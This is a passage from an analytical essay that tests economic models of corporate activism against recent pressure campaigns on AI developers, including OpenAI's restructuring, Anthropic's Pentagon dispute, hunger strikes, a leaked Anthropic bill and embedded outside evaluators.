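| What moves it | Its promises, charter and staff, as well as money | Lost sales and legal penalties |
| Demands it accepts | Those its managers think useful, even at some extra cost | Those that cost less than the threat |
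| Demands it resists | Those its managers think harmful | Those that cost more than the threat |

The models differ on which company campaigners will choose. Baron's 2009 model predicts Elm, his 2012 model predicts Fir, and his 2016 model predicts whichever company is more vulnerable to a campaign. Campaigners who want to expose hypocrisy will choose Elm if it has broken a promise. Almost any target fits one of these accounts, so the campaigners' reasons are better evidence of which account is right than their choice of company.

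### A charity's mission as a legal lever

The largest concession so far came from OpenAI. In December 2024 it proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and limit the nonprofit to charitable work in fields such as health and education. Campaigners petitioned California's attorney general to intervene, and Delaware's was already reviewing the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity.

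OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) still argued that many of the campaigners' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But it needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure, and up to half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring. In October it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware dropped its objections on similar terms.

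Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with both the original plan and OpenAI's previous structure. Some of the comparisons concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work.

| | Before | Proposed in December 2024 | Agreed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
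| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not legally binding |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

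How much OpenAI conceded depends on the baseline. The concession was large compared with the December 2024 proposal, which is a better baseline than the old structure. Even this comparison may be misleading, because Delaware's review began in October 2024, two months before OpenAI published the proposal. OpenAI may already have softened its plan by then, or may have asked for more than it expected to get.

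The attorneys general say that OpenAI changed course after their "engagement and prompting". Judging by the company's letter, its managers don't seem to have been persuaded by their critics. The case suggests that a legally binding mission gives outsiders leverage even over managers who want to loosen it. No attorney general could have made the same demand of Meta, which has never been a charity. However, this was mostly public politics, because the threat came from the state, with campaigners supplying arguments.

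Critics doubt that the concessions will change much. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but its failure somewhat supports Weissman's view. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about how the foundation would stay independent. Not For Private Gain adds that two-thirds of the other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board each year, and that the right to extra shares rewards the nonprofit for speed.

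The agreement does keep some pressure on OpenAI. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and the company must give 21 days' notice before it narrows the nonprofit's rights. Similar terms would have made it harder for Cedar to go back to its solvent.

### Customers, staff and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the strongest pressure came from a government, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei refused to lift the company's limits, saying "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (Outlook Business, *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*). The Trump administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). Anthropic said it would fight the label in court.

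This is the clearest case of a demand that a developer's managers thought harmful, and they refused it under a far larger threat than any activist could make. The refusal also helped the company commercially, as Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes a video of chalk writing outside Anthropic's offices that read "you give us courage". Conscience seems the simpler explanation for the refusal, though a very shrewd profit-maximizer might have foreseen this response.

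Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. Axios reports that the department had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, so the two companies' terms may have differed less than their reputations did. The group QuitGPT nevertheless urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Common Dreams reports that the group expected a boycott to work because chatbots are a highly competitive market. A dissatisfied customer could switch to Claude in a few minutes, which makes OpenAI soft in the sense of Baron's 2016 paper.

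Critics also accused Altman of hypocrisy, because he had expressed solidarity with Anthropic on television shortly before taking the contract it had lost. OpenAI's softness as a target, its visibility and the accusation of hypocrisy could each explain why activists chose it, so we can't infer from that choice which mattered most.

The size of the boycott is uncertain. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports the organizers' figure of 1.5 million people, which included those who had only shared a boycott message. Another report gives 1.5 million as the number of people who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT, and a later one gives 2.5 million pledges to leave. Even the largest figure is small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, many of whom pay nothing.

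Altman amended the contract's terms after the backlash, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*, but OpenAI kept the contract. We would expect this from a firm that concedes about as much as it stands to lose from the backlash. Altman may also have thought the critics had a point.

At Google, the pressure over military work came from staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind employees who were unionizing in May 2026 wanted an independent ethics body, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of Google's promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google made that promise after staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. It quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

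Google's conduct over those seven years resembles Cedar's. The company conceded when many employees objected, then withdrew the concession after the protest had faded. Its managers might instead have changed their minds about military AI or worried about losing contracts to rivals, so the resemblance isn't proof. The 2018 protest counts against one of the predictions, because Google has no binding mission, yet its staff cared enough about weapons to make it concede. Fir's managers may therefore be wrong to assume that their people came only for the pay. An ethics body and a right to refuse would be harder to withdraw than a statement on a website, which may be why the staff now want them.

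### Protest without much of a threat

On September 1, 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to help end the international AI race, and he wanted its CEO, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Two weeks later Anthropic had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

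Reichstadter seems to have hoped for moral allies inside the company. After recalling the story of Abraham pleading for Sodom, he said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who soon began his own hunger strike, argued at the time for targeting Anthropic. He agreed that it was more careful than its rivals, but thought its employees would argue about a hunger striker at the door and Amodei's own warnings about AI would make it awkward to ignore one. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting, and mentioned that earlier protests at OpenAI had got activists into trouble.

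The studies of boycotts offered little evidence that activists seek out managers with a conscience, but in this case two activists come close to saying that they did. Anthropic still didn't give in, for reasons consistent with the models. Stopping AI development would have ended its whole business, while the strike threatened it with some bad publicity. Its managers also believed that leaving the field to others would do harm.

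Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held their strike outside Google DeepMind in London and asked for much less, a statement that the company would halt if the other leading developers did. Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause. Stop The AI Race (2026), the group that organized later protests, points out that this had been the strikers' main request. The strike may have influenced him, but he spoke four months afterwards and had been warning about the dangers of AI for years.

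In March 2026 the group marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask their chief executives for the same promise. In its invitation, the group noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause and that OpenAI's charter still contained a commitment to stop competing in some circumstances, but it gave no comparable reason for choosing xAI. It scheduled 90 minutes at Anthropic, including time for people to gather, 30 at OpenAI and 15 at xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens of people came.

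A conditional promise should require a company to give up almost nothing, yet Hassabis said only that he was open to one, and Amodei said that if the race were just between him and Hassabis, they would "figure something out". Companies may fear that a promise would become the starting point for the next demand, which is the hold-up problem in Baron and Diermeier's model. Trazzi reports that even after Amodei and Altman had both called for the government to help pace AI development, the protesters went on to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

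In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians asked Google for specific changes that would cost it little. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and on any testing by outsiders. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, published a short safety report 22 days later and added details on April 28. The parliamentarians called this a breach of trust in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists their demands, including a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers, and a definition of deployment that covered any public release.

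Google answered that it was keeping its commitments, but it gave TIME some facts it had previously held back. It named three outside testers and said the British government's AI Security Institute had received the model only after the release. PauseAI had complained in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that none of Google's technical reports named the testers. The campaign therefore won some disclosure about one past model but no promise about future ones. The signatories had little to threaten Google with, because the British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

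Other companies had behaved no better. TIME reported at the time that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and Nolan notes that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said his group concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters in London were nearby, a consideration that none of the models includes.

### A draft bill and its critics

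On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state AI laws. Outside evaluators would have had to register but would not have needed a license.

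The objections to Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill came from people who mostly shared the company's stated aims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law. Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, was "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the company's business interests had prevailed and that its bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July.

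These critics couldn't take away Anthropic's customers, but they could stop vouching for the company, which matters because it recruits people who care about safety. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive, and within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this response dealt with details and missed the main problem, that Anthropic had offered Congress such a weak starting point.

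Bullock wrote in December that Anthropic's leaders had always said sensible things about legislation and that it was time to judge the company by its actions, according to the Chinese report 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei's full reply appears in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic had been wrong to make a partial text look like a finished bill and to write the clause on state laws so broadly. He said he hadn't read the text, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. He also said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

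He kept his position on the courts. He thought that an agency free to block models may approve them casually, and that having to justify itself to a judge makes it more rigorous. He conceded that this position seems to serve Anthropic's interests and that the company has its biases.

Anthropic thus conceded only where its chief executive came to agree with the critics. A mission-driven firm would do this, but so would a firm that gave up the clause it valued least. The power to block a model presumably matters much more to Anthropic than the exact scope of state disclosure laws.

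A costly demand is a better test. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for stronger laws. The suspicion that Anthropic wants strict rules to burden smaller rivals fits this case poorly, because Google can afford evaluators at least as easily and took the other side.

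### Letting evaluators in

On October 15, 2026, the day before the leak, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations will publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

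Moral concern would explain both decisions. Managers who worry that their models are dangerous have good reason to want a second opinion, and if they are right about the danger, they should want one even when it is embarrassing.

Strategic motives explain inviting evaluators equally well. If states are about to require evaluators, a company that invites them early can influence what the law requires and may look better after an accident. Amodei now wants legislation to require evaluators with employee-like access. This fits both motives, because a reciprocal altruist would want its rivals to do their share and a self-interested firm that had already paid for evaluators would want its rivals to pay too.

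OpenAI might also have been copying Anthropic, to avoid looking like the less responsible company. The order of events suggests this, but negotiating with four organizations takes time, so OpenAI may have begun before Anthropic's announcement. Dated drafts of the agreements would help settle this.

The backlash over the bill can't have caused Anthropic's decision, because it came afterwards. Later events could help distinguish between the other explanations. We would expect a company that cares about safety to keep its evaluators after a damaging report, and even after the threat of legislation has passed. If it was copying a rival, it should become less generous when the rival does.

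METR's part in both arrangements fits Baron's 2012 model only loosely. METR resembles his cooperative activist, but it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI rather than choosing one partner. Working with METR also did not shield Anthropic from criticism, which came the next day, although the critics were angry about a different subject.

### Whether to expect more of safety-minded companies

Many of these campaigns held Anthropic to a higher standard than Meta or xAI. Anthropic's own reasoning supports the higher standard. Hashim writes that the company has long argued that leading in AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to press for strong policy. If it used that influence to promote a weak bill, it would lose part of its justification for building powerful models.

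Another reason is a cautious company's influence. If a company known for its fear of AI asks for weak rules, lawmakers may conclude that nothing stronger is necessary, whereas from the same request by Meta they learn only that Meta dislikes regulation. Briscoe and Safford found that companies copied resistant firms more readily than receptive ones. By the same logic, a cautious company's support for weak rules is unusually persuasive.

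The main argument against a higher standard is that it discourages promises. Suppose a safety promise brings a developer $10 million in goodwill, but there is a one-in-four chance that the developer will break it and face a campaign costing $60 million. The average campaign cost of $15 million exceeds the goodwill, so the developer does better to say nothing. Campaigners could correct this by also penalizing silence. If a developer that promised nothing faced a campaign costing $20 million, it would do better to make the promise.

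Amodei adds that safety advocates often misjudge the politics. He says he spent weeks in 2024 redesigning SB 1047, a California safety bill that he thought would fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. An investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill, while safety advocates attacked the company for weakening the text. He believes the advocates' approach helped unite the opponents of regulation. He asks advocates not to assume that every disagreement comes from corporate interest.

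That is a reasonable request, but outsiders can't check his account of what was politically possible, and he has an interest in it. It is probably best to judge every company's conduct by the same standard and add a penalty for misleading people. Publishing a thin safety report is as dangerous at xAI as at Anthropic, but a company that has recruited staff and won trust by promising more should also be held accountable for that promise.

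Campaigners would need to praise companies as well as criticize them. They criticized Anthropic over its bill and its broken promise to pause, but when it refused the Pentagon, people downloaded its app and wrote thanks on the pavement.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The companies in these episodes differ in much more than motive. OpenAI and Google are large and well known, so campaigns against them attract attention whatever they have done. OpenAI depends heavily on consumers, who can boycott it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have headquarters in San Francisco, near many activists and close enough together for a march to reach both in a day. Governments were involved in OpenAI's restructuring and in the Pentagon dispute, and their power makes the concessions in those cases hard to compare with those that activists won alone.

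With those cautions, the cases support some of the predictions. Threats worked roughly in proportion to their size. Pressure from state officials led to a new corporate structure, a consumer boycott led to amended terms, and an open letter led to the release of a few facts about one model. Anthropic's managers resisted demands they thought harmful, from both a hunger striker and the Pentagon. Campaigners sometimes chose targets because an office was nearby, but they also cited the targets' conscience, commercial weakness and broken promises, as different models predict.

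Baron's 2012 model fits the cases worst. In the model, confrontational activists leave the responsible firm alone, but protesters went to Anthropic first and planned to spend the least time at xAI. The model assumes that activists agree about which firm is responsible. Reichstadter thought Anthropic was endangering his children, so he is unlikely to have considered it responsible.

None of the episodes shows whether a mission-driven developer concedes more than a profit-driven one under the same threat. The March protest came closest to a fair comparison because protesters made the same demand of three companies on one afternoon, but they threatened so little that all three could safely ignore them. Meta faced little of this pressure, so its lack of concessions doesn't prove that it is hard to influence. Companies may also have made concessions in private. A researcher could learn more by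 asking several developers for the same costly safety measure, with the backing of the same large customer, and recording what each offered.
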